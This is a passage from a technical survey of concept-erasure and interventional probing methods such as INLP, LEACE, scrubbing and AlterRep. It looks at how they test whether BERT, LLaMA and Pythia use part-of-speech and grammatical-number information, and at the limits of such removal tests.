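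| Class | Words | Before (%) | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 34 | 88.24 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
| Particle | 9 | 100.00 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adposition | 23 | 56.52 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Punctuation | 47 | 74.47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 |
| Noun | 117 | 53.85 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verb | 52 | 42.31 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

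With these class sizes, the full set contains about 330 words. INLP causes a net loss of 81 correct predictions, 27 of them on determiners. LEACE causes a net loss of 27, of which 23 are on determiners, so the effect that remains under LEACE is mostly on determiners. The loss on determiners under LEACE is about as large as the 65.66 points that Elazar and colleagues measured with INLP on a much larger sample.

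The results for particles changed the most between the two studies. Particles had the largest loss of any class in the original test, 77.66 points, whereas here LEACE did not harm any of the nine tested. Nine words is a very small sample, but if the true loss were still near 78 points, LEACE would almost certainly have harmed at least one of them.

More precise removal therefore doesn't solve the problem that category and word identity overlap. It leaves the effect concentrated in determiners, where the two are hardest to separate. For nouns and verbs in the sample, accuracy didn't fall at the last layer under LEACE, although their probabilities may have fallen without changing the top prediction.

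All the figures come from single runs on one model. The researchers say that repeated runs gave similar results, but that they didn't have the resources to repeat every condition the same number of times. They recommend trying mean projection first because it needs less compute, then LEACE if the controls raise doubts.

### Scrubbing every layer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues edited only BERT's last layer. The two studies that edited one layer at a time disagree on where INLP has its largest effect. But *LEACE* found that its own method had the largest effect at layer 11, which matches the unmasked result of Elazar and colleagues.

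An edit to layer 11 would do more harm than an edit to layer 4 even if BERT relied on part of speech equally at every layer, because eight layers can recover the category after the earlier edit and only one can after the later edit. The agreement above therefore doesn't mean that BERT uses part of speech mainly at layer 11.

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, prevents this kind of recovery by removing the property again at every layer. The procedure has five steps.

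1. Run a sample of tagged text through the model's embedding, and collect the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Fit a LEACE edit to these vectors and tags, and store it.
3. Apply the edit, then pass the edited vectors through the first layer, whose weights stay as they are.
4. Fit a new edit to the vectors that come out, apply it, and pass the result through the next layer. Repeat this to the top of the model.
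5. Run new text through the model with all the stored edits in place, and measure how well it predicts that text.

The order matters because each edit changes the data for the next one. If a researcher fitted all the edits to the intact model, the later ones would remove class differences from vectors that no longer occur once the first edit is in place. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which uses scrubbing to remove speaker gender from speech recognition models, points out that the layers therefore can't be fitted in parallel. Fitting the edits takes little memory because LEACE needs only running totals for the means and covariances, not the stored vectors.

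Scrubbing hides the category from linear classifiers at the points between layers. Within a layer, the network can still compute the category from nonlinear traces and use it before the next edit. Scrubbing also affects every position, so a left-to-right model loses the category of every earlier word in its context as well as that of the latest word.

The *LEACE* experiments applied scrubbing to LLaMA and Pythia and measured cross-entropy in bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂p over all tokens divided by the number of bytes in the text. This makes it easier to compare models that split text into different tokens. LLaMA 7B has a cross-entropy of 0.69 bits per byte when intact and 1.73 after LEACE removes part of speech from every layer. Removing random directions instead leaves it at 0.69. For a six-byte word, counting the space, the increase means that the typical probability of the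 correct word falls from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 1,300.

The random control doesn't show that this loss came entirely from the missing tags, so it doesn't establish that LLaMA depends heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. As in BERT, a few random directions make up a tiny share of the vector, which has 4,096 dimensions at each layer of LLaMA 7B. The directions that separate determiners, nouns and punctuation may account for far more of the vector's length, and removing that much at each of 32 layers could damage the model whatever information was lost.

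The increase in loss depends heavily on the removal method. Scrubbing LLaMA 7B with spectral attribute removal (SAL) gives 3.24 bits per byte, 1.51 more than with LEACE. This difference is larger than the whole increase of 1.04 that LEACE causes over the unscrubbed model. LEACE already hides the tags from every linear classifier on the data used to fit it, so SAL has no further linear tag information to remove. The extra 1.51 bits must therefore come mainly from how SAL changes the rest of the vector.

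### Worse than ignoring the context

Scrubbing Pythia 12B with LEACE raises its loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. This is worse than the 2.66 of a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

Missing information can't explain this. Let R′ be the scrubbed final vector, Y the next token and q the model's predicted distribution. The model's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

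cross-entropy = H(Y | R′) + average KL(p(Y | R′) ‖ q).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of R′. It can't exceed H(Y), the uncertainty without any context, because the best predictor could always ignore R′. The second part is the loss added because the frozen output layer doesn't make the best use of the vectors it receives. If we take the unigram score of 2.66 as H(Y), this part must be at least 3.20 − 2.66 = 0.54 bits per byte. At least a fifth of Pythia's increase of 2.58 bits therefore comes from a mismatch between the edited vectors and the output layer's weights.

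The true share could be much larger than the bound of 0.54, because the scrubbed vectors may still contain most of the information about the next token in a form the output layer can no longer read. The same may be true of LLaMA, although its score of 1.73 is too low to reveal the problem. Pythia's larger rise in score does not show that it depends on part of speech more than LLaMA does.

The cause of the mismatch is uncertain. Each layer receives vectors slightly different from those it learned to process, and the errors may grow over the 36 layers of Pythia 12B. A few outlier tokens with much longer vectors than the rest could make this worse by dominating the class means and the covariance matrix, so that the edit fits ordinary tokens poorly. A researcher could estimate the size of the mismatch by retraining only the output layer on the scrubbed vectors. Any recovery in performance would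 show that the information was still there.

The tags also add some uncertainty, because the large text samples used for LLaMA and Pythia have no human annotation and spaCy tagged them automatically. Scrubbing therefore removes whatever linearly predicts spaCy's output, including any errors on ambiguous words like "suit", where knowing the part of speech adds the most to knowing the word. Tagging errors are unlikely to explain a loss as large as LLaMA's, but they make it harder to separate the effect of grammatical categories from that of typical properties of particular words.

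### An even smaller edit

Since much of the harm seems to come from the edits, a smaller edit might give a better estimate. EleutherAI's blog post *Oracle LEACE* proves that the oracle version of LEACE, which uses each word's true tag, is the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the tag.

According to the post, this edit can make the tag easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and one number in the vector is +1 for 60% of nouns and 40% of verbs, and −1 for the rest. Guessing from the sign gives the right category 60% of the time. The class means are 0.2 for nouns and −0.2 for verbs, so the edit subtracts 0.2 from the nouns' values, giving 0.8 and −1.2, and adds 0.2 to the verbs' values, giving 1.2 and −0.8. Both means are now zero, as linear guardedness requires, but each of the four values occurs in only one category, so a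 nonlinear classifier can tell nouns from verbs every time.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't cause this, because it doesn't use the tag of the word it is editing. EleutherAI suspects that the oracle version is most useful with frozen models, such as those in amnesic probing, because they can't learn the new pattern. The last layer of BERT would be the safest place to try it, since few later computations could use the nonlinear trace.

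### Narrower syntactic features

Scrubbing a whole tag set shows at most that a model needs some of the distinctions in it. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, removed much narrower properties. They trained small Transformers with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas (semantic parsing). They didn't use pretrained models because the pretraining data might already have included the structures that were supposed to be new in the test sentences.

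In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The models were almost perfect on familiar structures but reached only 47.0% on the new one in translation and 55.3% in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for subnetworks (subsets of the trained weights) that handled the new structure better, and found some that scored over 91% in both tasks.

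They scrubbed two kinds of syntactic label from these subnetworks, one marking where phrases begin and end and the other giving each word's grammatical relation. Removing all the phrase labels reduced accuracy to nearly zero in both parsing and translation, while removing all the relation labels did so only in parsing. Accuracy fell by much less when they removed only the phrase labels for modified indirect objects, though these are the labels the new sentences seem to require.

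Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks partly rely on a solution that doesn't follow the syntactic rules. The result fits that account, but another possible explanation is that a layer recovers the narrow label from the general phrase labels, which the scrubbing leaves in place. The same issue would arise for parts of speech if a researcher removed only the distinction between nouns and other words but left information about neighbouring determiners.

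In a second test, the prepositional phrase modified the subject. Scrubbing the phrase labels for modified subjects harmed the subnetworks almost as much as scrubbing all phrase labels, but scrubbing the labels for modified direct objects improved accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. The subnetworks had apparently associated modification too strongly with direct objects. Removing a property can thus help a model that uses it wrongly, and measuring only drops in accuracy would miss this dependence.

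Kumon and Yanaka also checked whether scrubbing damaged other information, and the same check would be useful for LLaMA and Pythia. They trained a linear classifier on the scrubbed encoder to translate individual content words, which requires no syntax. For the full translation models, the share of sentences with every content word correct was 90.1% before scrubbing, 88.8% after scrubbing phrase labels and 90.0% after scrubbing relation labels. The largest drop in a subnetwork was from 88.0% to 81.2%. The encoder therefore kept most of its information about word meaning, even though sentence translation collapsed.

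Their check that scrubbing had worked is less convincing. The share of sentences in which probes got every label right was 0% in nearly all conditions and never above 9.7%. But a probe that labelled 70% of words correctly would get every label right in only about 3% of ten-word sentences if its errors were independent. Accuracy per word would better measure how much information remained.

### Newer models

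The closest experiment on more recent models removes a sentence's whole part-of-speech sequence rather than the tags of single words. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and repeated the work on Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

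For each sentence X, they averaged the representations of other sentences with the same tag sequence to get a syntactic centroid S, in which differences of meaning should largely cancel out. They then deleted the component of X along S:

X − ((X·S)/(S·S)) S.

To measure the effect, they checked whether sentences that are close neighbours in one half of the dataset have partners that are close neighbours in the other. The score is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if the nearest neighbours all match. Before the edit, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the vectors of the last six tokens into one long vector. Deleting the centroid's direction removed a significant part of this similarity.

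As a control, they deleted the centroid of a different, randomly chosen tag sequence. This generally did less harm, but it was also quite damaging for the joined vectors in the middle layers. The researchers leave the reason to future work. The damage may occur because all the centroids contain the average of the whole dataset, so deleting any of them would remove much of the same shared component, along with whatever is specific to its tag sequence.

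Removing a sentence's meaning in the same way, with the average of its translations into six languages as the centroid, left syntactic similarity largely unchanged. Removing syntax had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. This asymmetry is a reason to expect that removing part-of-speech information would also damage meaning, even in very large models. Because the experiment measures similarity between representations rather than word prediction, it adds evidence that syntactic information is present in DeepSeek-V3, but not that the model uses it. The evidence of use from scrubbing still comes from LLaMA and Pythia.

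## What a removal test can and cannot establish

Removing part-of-speech information makes BERT, LLaMA and Pythia worse at predicting words, and researchers usually conclude that these models use parts of speech. This follows only if the edit removes part-of-speech information and nothing else, and if the rest of the model processes the edited vectors as it would ordinary ones. The experiments so far don't fully meet either condition.

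### Features that correlate with the category

INLP uses classifiers to find the directions it deletes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can use unrelated features even when it could classify correctly without them. Their proof applies to classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin, such as support vector machines.

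Suppose that x₁ encodes a word's category and x₂ encodes something else, such as its frequency. Half the nouns are at (1, 1) and half at (3, −1), while half the verbs are at (−1, −1) and half at (−3, 1). The sign of x₁ always identifies the category, and x₂ alone doesn't help predict it. But a classifier that uses only x₁ leaves some words 1 unit from its boundary, while one that uses x₁ + x₂ leaves every word about 1.41 units away. The classifier with the widest gap between nouns and verbs therefore gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight.

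A model that uses only the sign of x₂ ignores the category. INLP's first projection moves half the words to (0, 0), where the model can do no better than chance. The category of the other half can still be predicted, so INLP runs a second round and deletes everything. Amnesic probing would show the model's accuracy falling to chance, even though the model never used the category. Mean projection and LEACE would leave x₂ intact, because the class means differ only in x₁.

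Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have used the property being removed. One classifier decided whether a sentence contained a number word, such as "fifteen", and the property to remove was sentence length. They trained the classifier on sentences that all had the same length label, then ran INLP on datasets that differed in how often the number-word and length labels agreed. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, in every dataset, and it fell faster when the labels agreed more often.

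Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the dataset where the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. By then, INLP had mixed sentence length into the features the classifier used, so changing the length shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25%, more than before the removal.

Part of this failure is specific to INLP, but the correlation would be a problem for any method. If the two labels agree in 80% of sentences, whether a sentence contains a number word predicts its length label 80% of the time. An edit that hides length must therefore also remove some information about number words. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* makes the general point that when a property is entangled with other content, no edit can fully delete the property and fully preserve that content.

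Parts of speech correlate with word frequency and position as well as word identity. Most English determiners are very common, and written sentences usually end with a punctuation mark. Removing part-of-speech information therefore also removes some information about a word's frequency and position. The random-direction control can't detect this, because random directions have no particular connection with parts of speech.

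One safeguard is to check whether classifiers can still predict these other features after the edit, which later studies score as selectivity. Another is to hold the correlated feature constant. For example, a researcher could fit the edit only on words like "suit", comparing each word's uses as a noun with its uses as a verb, so that word identity and overall frequency could not explain the difference. But this would exclude words like "the", which is nearly always a determiner, and determiners account for most of the effect that remains in BERT under LEACE.

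### What linear removal leaves behind

Elazar and colleagues assumed that BERT's output layer could not recover a linearly removed tag, because the layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that the choice between words can still reveal the tag, even though no single word's score does.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four equally common words, and an edit leaves its final vectors in these positions:

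| Correct word | Category | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | (1, 1) |
| time | noun | (−1, −1) |
| eat | verb | (−1, 1) |
| run | verb | (1, −1) |

Nouns and verbs both have the mean (0, 0), so the tag is linearly guarded. If each word's output vector is three times its position in the table, then at (1, 1) "dog" scores 6, "eat" and "run" score 0, and "time" scores −6, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.995. The output layer predicts all four words correctly, and each word has only one category, so the predictions identify the category even though no linear classifier can recover it from the vectors.

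Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under a simplifying assumption, a classifier with only two outputs can't leak a two-valued property in this way. To test classifiers with more outputs, they used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then trained classifiers with 2 to 64 outputs to make predictions that would reveal gender. With 4 to 8 outputs, the predictions revealed almost all of it. But they trained these classifiers to leak gender, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary output layer would leak.

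The results of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues imply that part-of-speech information can still be recovered from BERT's output after linear removal. When they used LEACE to remove coarse tags from the vectors of unmasked tokens, linear probes recovered only 25.87% of the tags, yet BERT still returned the correct word 90.18% of the time. Looking up each returned word's usual tag would recover most of the tags. The drop in accuracy after linear removal can therefore underestimate how much the output depends on category information, because the output layer can still use what remains.

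### Removing nonlinear traces

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove nonlinear information by adding features to each vector. With a quadratic kernel, for example, (x₁, x₂) gains the product x₁x₂, which is +1 for both nouns in the table above and −1 for both verbs. They used the R-LACE game to delete one direction in this expanded space, then trained a network to convert each original vector into one whose expanded features matched the edited ones.

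They tried this on gender in GloVe vectors, where classifiers were over 99% accurate before the removal. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the removal averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 97% of the time, whichever kernel the removal used. For polynomial kernels, just changing the classifier's settings raised its accuracy from 59% to 98%.

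In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) replaced INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network. Let f(x) be the network's score, positive for one class and negative for the other. In each round, they train a new network and move every vector to

x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f is linear around x, the new score is exactly zero, so the network can't tell the classes apart. When f is linear everywhere and has no constant term, the formula is the same as INLP's projection. On GloVe, a nonlinear classifier recovered gender with 94.42% accuracy after INLP, 96.20% after kernel-based removal and 69.89% after this method.

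Training a model from the start to defeat a classifier is not a reliable alternative. *LEACE* points out that new classifiers can often recover the information. More recent methods get closer to full removal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reduced a gender classifier's accuracy on BERT's vectors for biographies to about 56%, close to chance, while a profession classifier still scored about 74%. At the same level of removal, the profession classifier scored 56% to 61% with the method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026).

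The newer method converts each biography's vector into a new code, and the profession classifier is trained on these codes. A frozen language model hasn't been trained on such codes, so we can't simply replace BERT's vectors with them and measure how its predictions change.

More complete removal would also make a positive result almost inevitable. Suppose an edit removes everything about a hidden word's coarse tag from BERT's final vector. BERT would then be as likely to predict a determiner where a noun is missing as where a determiner is missing. A prediction can be correct only if its category matches that of the hidden word. Let p_t be the share of hidden words with tag t, and q_t the share of predictions with that tag. If every word has only one possible tag, then

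accuracy ≤ Σ p_t·q_t ≤ the largest p_t.

Completely removing the category of the word to be predicted would reduce BERT's masked accuracy from 56.98% to about 32% or less, because the most common coarse tag in the treebank covers 31.76% of the words. Words with several possible tags raise this limit somewhat. The same limit applies to a model that has memorised word combinations and has no separate state for the category, so complete removal can't distinguish between the two accounts of how the model works. LEACE leaves masked accuracy at 50.44%, well above the limit, because it hides the tags only from linear classifiers.

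This limit doesn't apply to the category of a word the model has already read, because the next word doesn't determine that category. A removal test of that category can therefore be more informative, although it has the same problem with correlated features.

### Vectors the model does not normally produce

The layers that come after an edit were trained on the vectors that the model normally produces, so they may work badly on other vectors, whatever information those vectors contain.

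In the toy model with two numbers, for example, h₂ stores the category as −1 for a verb and +1 for a noun. Suppose a later layer computes |h₂|, which is always 1, and the model's predictions depend on this constant. Changing h₂ from +1 to −1 would have no effect, so the model doesn't use the category. But removing the category sets h₂ to 0, which changes the constant from 1 to 0 and could ruin every prediction.

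Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce vectors outside the natural distribution. They tested adding mean differences, reconstructing vectors with sparse features and exchanging learned subspaces, but not INLP or LEACE. They also showed that an edit can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. In a small network they constructed, adding the average difference between two classes moved two inputs from one class to the other, but for one of them the change went through a unit that stays at zero on every natural input.

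Such departures are harmless if they have no effect on later layers. If v is the change to a vector h, W is the next layer's weight matrix, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer computes the same result. Otherwise, an edit that seems harmless on one set of sentences can alter the predictions on another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the edited vectors depart from natural ones in directions that affect later layers, and repeating the test in different contexts.

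This problem is clearest in Pythia, which did worse after scrubbing than a model that ignores context. It should be smaller in experiments on BERT's last layer, where only the output layer follows the edit. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size also helps but doesn't rule the problem out, since one edit can produce more unnatural results than another of the same size.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with a penalty that keeps each edited vector close to the average of natural vectors with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. An edit that turns a noun's representation into a verb's could be kept close to natural verb vectors in this way, but removal has no such target, because every word in a treebank has a part of speech and there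 are no natural vectors for words without one.

### When removal does no harm

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tried amnesic probing on a task whose relevant features they knew. Each question changes a noun phrase in a sentence and asks whether the new sentence follows from the old one. For instance, "she saw a dog" implies "she saw an animal", but "she didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "she didn't see an animal". The answer depends on two features:

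- the relation between the phrases (whether the new one is more general, more specific or unrelated)
- the type of context (whether it preserves the truth of the sentence when the phrase becomes more general or when it becomes more specific).

The researchers applied INLP to the final vector of several models trained for this kind of inference. One of them, a version of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, answered 79.79% of the questions correctly before the removal.

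| Information removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.58 | 40.23 | +0.06 |
| Type of context | 87.65 | 41.43 | −0.09 |
| Both features | 64.48 | 20.53 | +0.32 |
| Correct answer | 78.05 | 40.56 | −1.57 |

The last row shows why the usual inference, that the model uses neither feature, is flawed. After INLP had supposedly removed the correct answer, the model still gave it about 78% of the time, while a linear probe on the same vectors scored about 41%. The answer was therefore still in the vectors in a form that the model could use.

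Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors hold the information redundantly and that INLP removed too few directions. They discount nonlinear traces because the model's final layer is linear. But a linear layer choosing between the same labels as the probe could not do so much better than the best possible probe, because a probe could have the same weights. Either INLP's classifiers missed a rule that the model uses, or the model extracts the answer in a way that no linear probe can.

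The result also varied between models. Removing the correct answer from another version of RoBERTa lowered its accuracy by 16.53 points. In a BERT model that got fewer than half the questions right, removing both features raised accuracy by 13.68 points.

Even after a successful removal, an unchanged output can have several explanations besides the model not using parts of speech:

- The model may have used the category at an earlier layer, before the edit. Removing it from earlier layers would test this.
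- Later layers may recompute the category, as they seem to do in unmasked BERT.
- The model may draw on both the category and memorised word combinations, either of which is enough to predict the next word. Removing the category then changes nothing, even if the model normally relies on it. Under a definition of use based on changes in output, such a category counts as unused.
- The probabilities may have changed without affecting the top prediction, if the researcher measured only accuracy.

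### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues also reversed the test with a method they call mnestic probing, which keeps the directions that INLP found and deletes all the others. If P is INLP's removal matrix, the edited vector is (I − P)x instead of Px. This tests whether those directions are enough for the task, whereas ordinary removal tests whether the model needs them.

They measured task accuracy as they added the directions from each round of INLP. Accuracy rose sharply with the directions for the correct answer and for the two features combined, and almost as sharply with those for the relation between phrases. It rose much less sharply with the directions for the type of context, and not dramatically faster than with random directions. These results are more plausible than those of ordinary removal, which suggested that the model used neither the features nor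 the answer.

Results with random directions varied widely, however. Keeping three sometimes matched the full model's accuracy, while other selections did much worse. A single random control can be misleading, so the researchers recommend comparing the probe's directions with several random sets of the same size. Accuracy also tends to rise as more directions are kept, whatever they encode. The kept directions may include correlated features, and deleting most of a vector can move it much further from the model's normal range than deleting a few directions.

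Word accuracy would be an unsuitable measure in a removal test for parts of speech. The 11 dimensions that separate 12 tags might be enough for BERT to predict that the missing word is a noun, but they could hardly identify which of thousands of nouns it is. A fairer measure would be how often the predicted word has the correct part of speech.

### What each result permits

The strongest positive result is that predictions get much worse after linear removal but not after random edits of the same size, and that the removal leaves other features intact. This shows that the model's predictions in that setting depend on the directions that separate the parts of speech at the edited layer. It doesn't show that the model represents a part of speech separately from the words that belong to it.

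If neither accuracy nor the probabilities change, the most a researcher can conclude is that the model doesn't need the linearly decodable category information at that layer and in those positions. To conclude that it doesn't need any category information there, the researcher would also have to show that strong nonlinear probes can't recover the category from the edited vectors. Ruling out any use of parts of speech would require the same result at every layer and position where the model could store or recompute the category.

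## Changing syntactic information instead of deleting it

Almost any damage to a vector can make a model's predictions worse, so a drop in accuracy after deletion is weak evidence about what the model uses. Changing the category instead allows a more specific test. If a model uses the category of "suit", changing it from verb to noun should make "me" less likely and "is" more likely, and the reverse change should have the opposite effect, a pattern that arbitrary damage is unlikely to produce.

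In the toy model with w = −3, changing h₂ from −1 (verb) to +1 (noun) lowers the probability of "me" from 0.98 to 0.12, while deleting the category only lowers it to 0.73. Replacement also correctly shows that the model that uses only |h₂| doesn't depend on whether the word is a noun or a verb, because swapping the categories leaves |h₂| at 1 and the output unchanged.

A replacement removes the old value and adds a new one, and both steps seem to matter. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports 2,400 attempts to change the answer to a fill-in-the-blank question by swapping the concept behind it. A swap counted as clean if the new answer entered the model's ten most likely words and the old one dropped out. In all five models tested, doing both produced more clean swaps than only adding the new concept or only removing the old one.

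### Pushing a vector across a classifier's boundary

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) turned INLP into a replacement method called AlterRep. They tested it on sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy", where "the officers love" is a relative clause. The verb "is" stands outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of the clause, it should predict "are" to agree with "officers".

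AlterRep has three steps.

1. Run INLP to find directions w₁, …, w_m that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions.
2. Split the vector h into its components along these directions and the remainder, h_N.
3. Leave h_N alone, and give every component the sign of the intended class.

If the directions have length 1, the two edited vectors are

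h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w_i · h| w_i (inside the clause)
h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w_i · h| w_i (outside the clause).

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. With the paper's value of 4, a component of −0.5 becomes +2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻.

The training sentences controlled for two confounds. The same words appeared inside and outside relative clauses, so word identity alone couldn't separate the classes. For example, "book" appeared in both "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to capture number agreement.

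In the test, the researchers masked "is" or "are", edited the vector at the mask in one layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured the probability of error as p(wrong form) / (p(wrong form) + p(right form)). In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, this probability was 8% before any edit. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of BERT-base. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 percentage points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error.

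BERT had little room for improvement, so the researchers also looked separately at the sentences it had originally got wrong. On those sentences, the second edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points. This figure is less convincing on its own, since many disturbances would help when the starting prediction is wrong.

As grammar predicts, the edits had no significant effect in sentences without a relative clause or in sentences whose two nouns had the same number. Editing ten random subspaces didn't produce the predicted pattern. Edits using directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT partly shares one representation across them.

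Probes could identify relative clauses at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that the lack of effect elsewhere doesn't prove the information is unused, because later nonlinear layers may transform the edited vector in ways a linear method can't account for.

### Editing a vector until a probe reads a different parse

A parse is an analysis of how the words in a sentence fit together. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences with two possible parses and edited BERT's vectors to favour one or the other. They first trained probes on parse trees. A distance probe predicts the number of links between two words in the tree, and a depth probe predicts how far each word is from the root.

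To edit a sentence's vectors z, they kept the probe f fixed and repeatedly applied a version of

z′ ← z′ − ε ∇L(f(z′), p),

starting from z′ = z. Here p is the intended parse, L is the probe's error and ε is a small step size. Training normally changes the probe to fit the vectors, whereas this procedure changes the vectors to fit the probe. They then passed z′ through the rest of BERT, a 24-layer version in this case.

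One set of 60 sentences comes close to testing part of speech. In "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", the masked word could be an adverb such as "immediately" or a noun or pronoun such as "she". In the adverb parse, "the vet" is the subject of "ran", while in the noun parse it is the object of "scratched". Edits from a three-layer distance probe made adverbs significantly more likely under the adverb parse than under the noun parse at layers 5 to 19. In a second set, the edits shifted BERT's predictions between "was" and "were" in sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog were falling".

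BERT's prediction therefore moved from one word class to another when the researchers changed its representation of the sentence structure. But they did not edit a part-of-speech value directly, so BERT may not represent the masked word's category separately from that structure.

Gradient edits resemble adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input that cause a network to misclassify it. Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits move between two valid readings rather than towards a wrong answer. Not every edit worked, which also supports their reply. Depth probes recovered the parse well, but editing with them had no consistent effect on BERT's output, so changing a probe's prediction wasn't enough to change the output consistently.

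### Redundant copies can hide use

Edits to a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions had little effect. A follow-up paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), showed how such a result can be misleading. Suppose a vector stores the category twice, in h₂ and h₃, and the later layers use only h₂. A probe can reach perfect accuracy using only h₃. Edits that follow the probe's gradient then change h₃ but not h₂, so the output stays the same even though the model uses the category.

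They found signs of this kind of redundancy in BERT. At the fourth layer, the first half of each vector carried an estimated 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of information about the word's depth in the parse tree, and the second half carried 2.6. The whole vector carried only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been about 4.8.

They solved this by training the probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the input at each training step. Because any one copy of the syntactic information may be hidden, a probe learns to use all the copies, and its gradient changes all of them. With 40% of the inputs hidden, even the depth probes shifted the original BERT's predictions. The question-answering model responded to the edits too, though part of the difference came from training the probes for longer.

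The researchers also improved that model's answers by inserting the correct parse. Their test questions included "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where the plural verb "were" shows that the answer is the keys. The improvement is especially useful evidence because an edit that only damaged the model would rarely improve its answers. By contrast, editing two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another never shifted the models' probabilities by more than 1 point.

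Redundant copies of syntactic information are a greater problem when replacing that information than when removing it completely with linear methods, because complete linear removal deletes every linear copy. An edit based on one probe, or on only eight directions, can leave a copy that the model can still use.

### Where BERT uses grammatical number

An edit must also reach the position where the model stores the information at that layer. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, mapped these positions for subject-verb agreement. They removed number information instead of changing it, but they used a task that can't be solved without it. To fill in a masked verb after "The boy that holds the keys", BERT has to rank "goes" above "go", so it needs the number of "boy".

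They applied INLP at one layer and one position at a time. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the agreement task, in percentage points.

| Layer edited | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions lowered the score by at most 6 points at layer 0 and 1 point elsewhere. BERT therefore depends on the noun's vector in the lower layers and on the masked verb's vector in the upper ones. But at layer 8, neither removal lowered the score by more than 4 points. Someone who tested only that layer could easily conclude that BERT doesn't use number, when the information is probably in other words' vectors or in both the noun's and the masked verb's.

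A further test supports the first explanation. Lasri and colleagues blocked the attention connections that let one token's vector take in information from another's. Blocking the masked verb's access to the noun over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while blocking every token's access to the noun lowered it by up to about 40. Much of the information about number must therefore reach the verb through other words.

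The study also found that BERT represents number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the noun directions from the masked verb, or the verb directions from the noun, barely hurt performance. In the lowest layers, probes trained on nouns systematically predicted the wrong number for verbs, possibly because forms like "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

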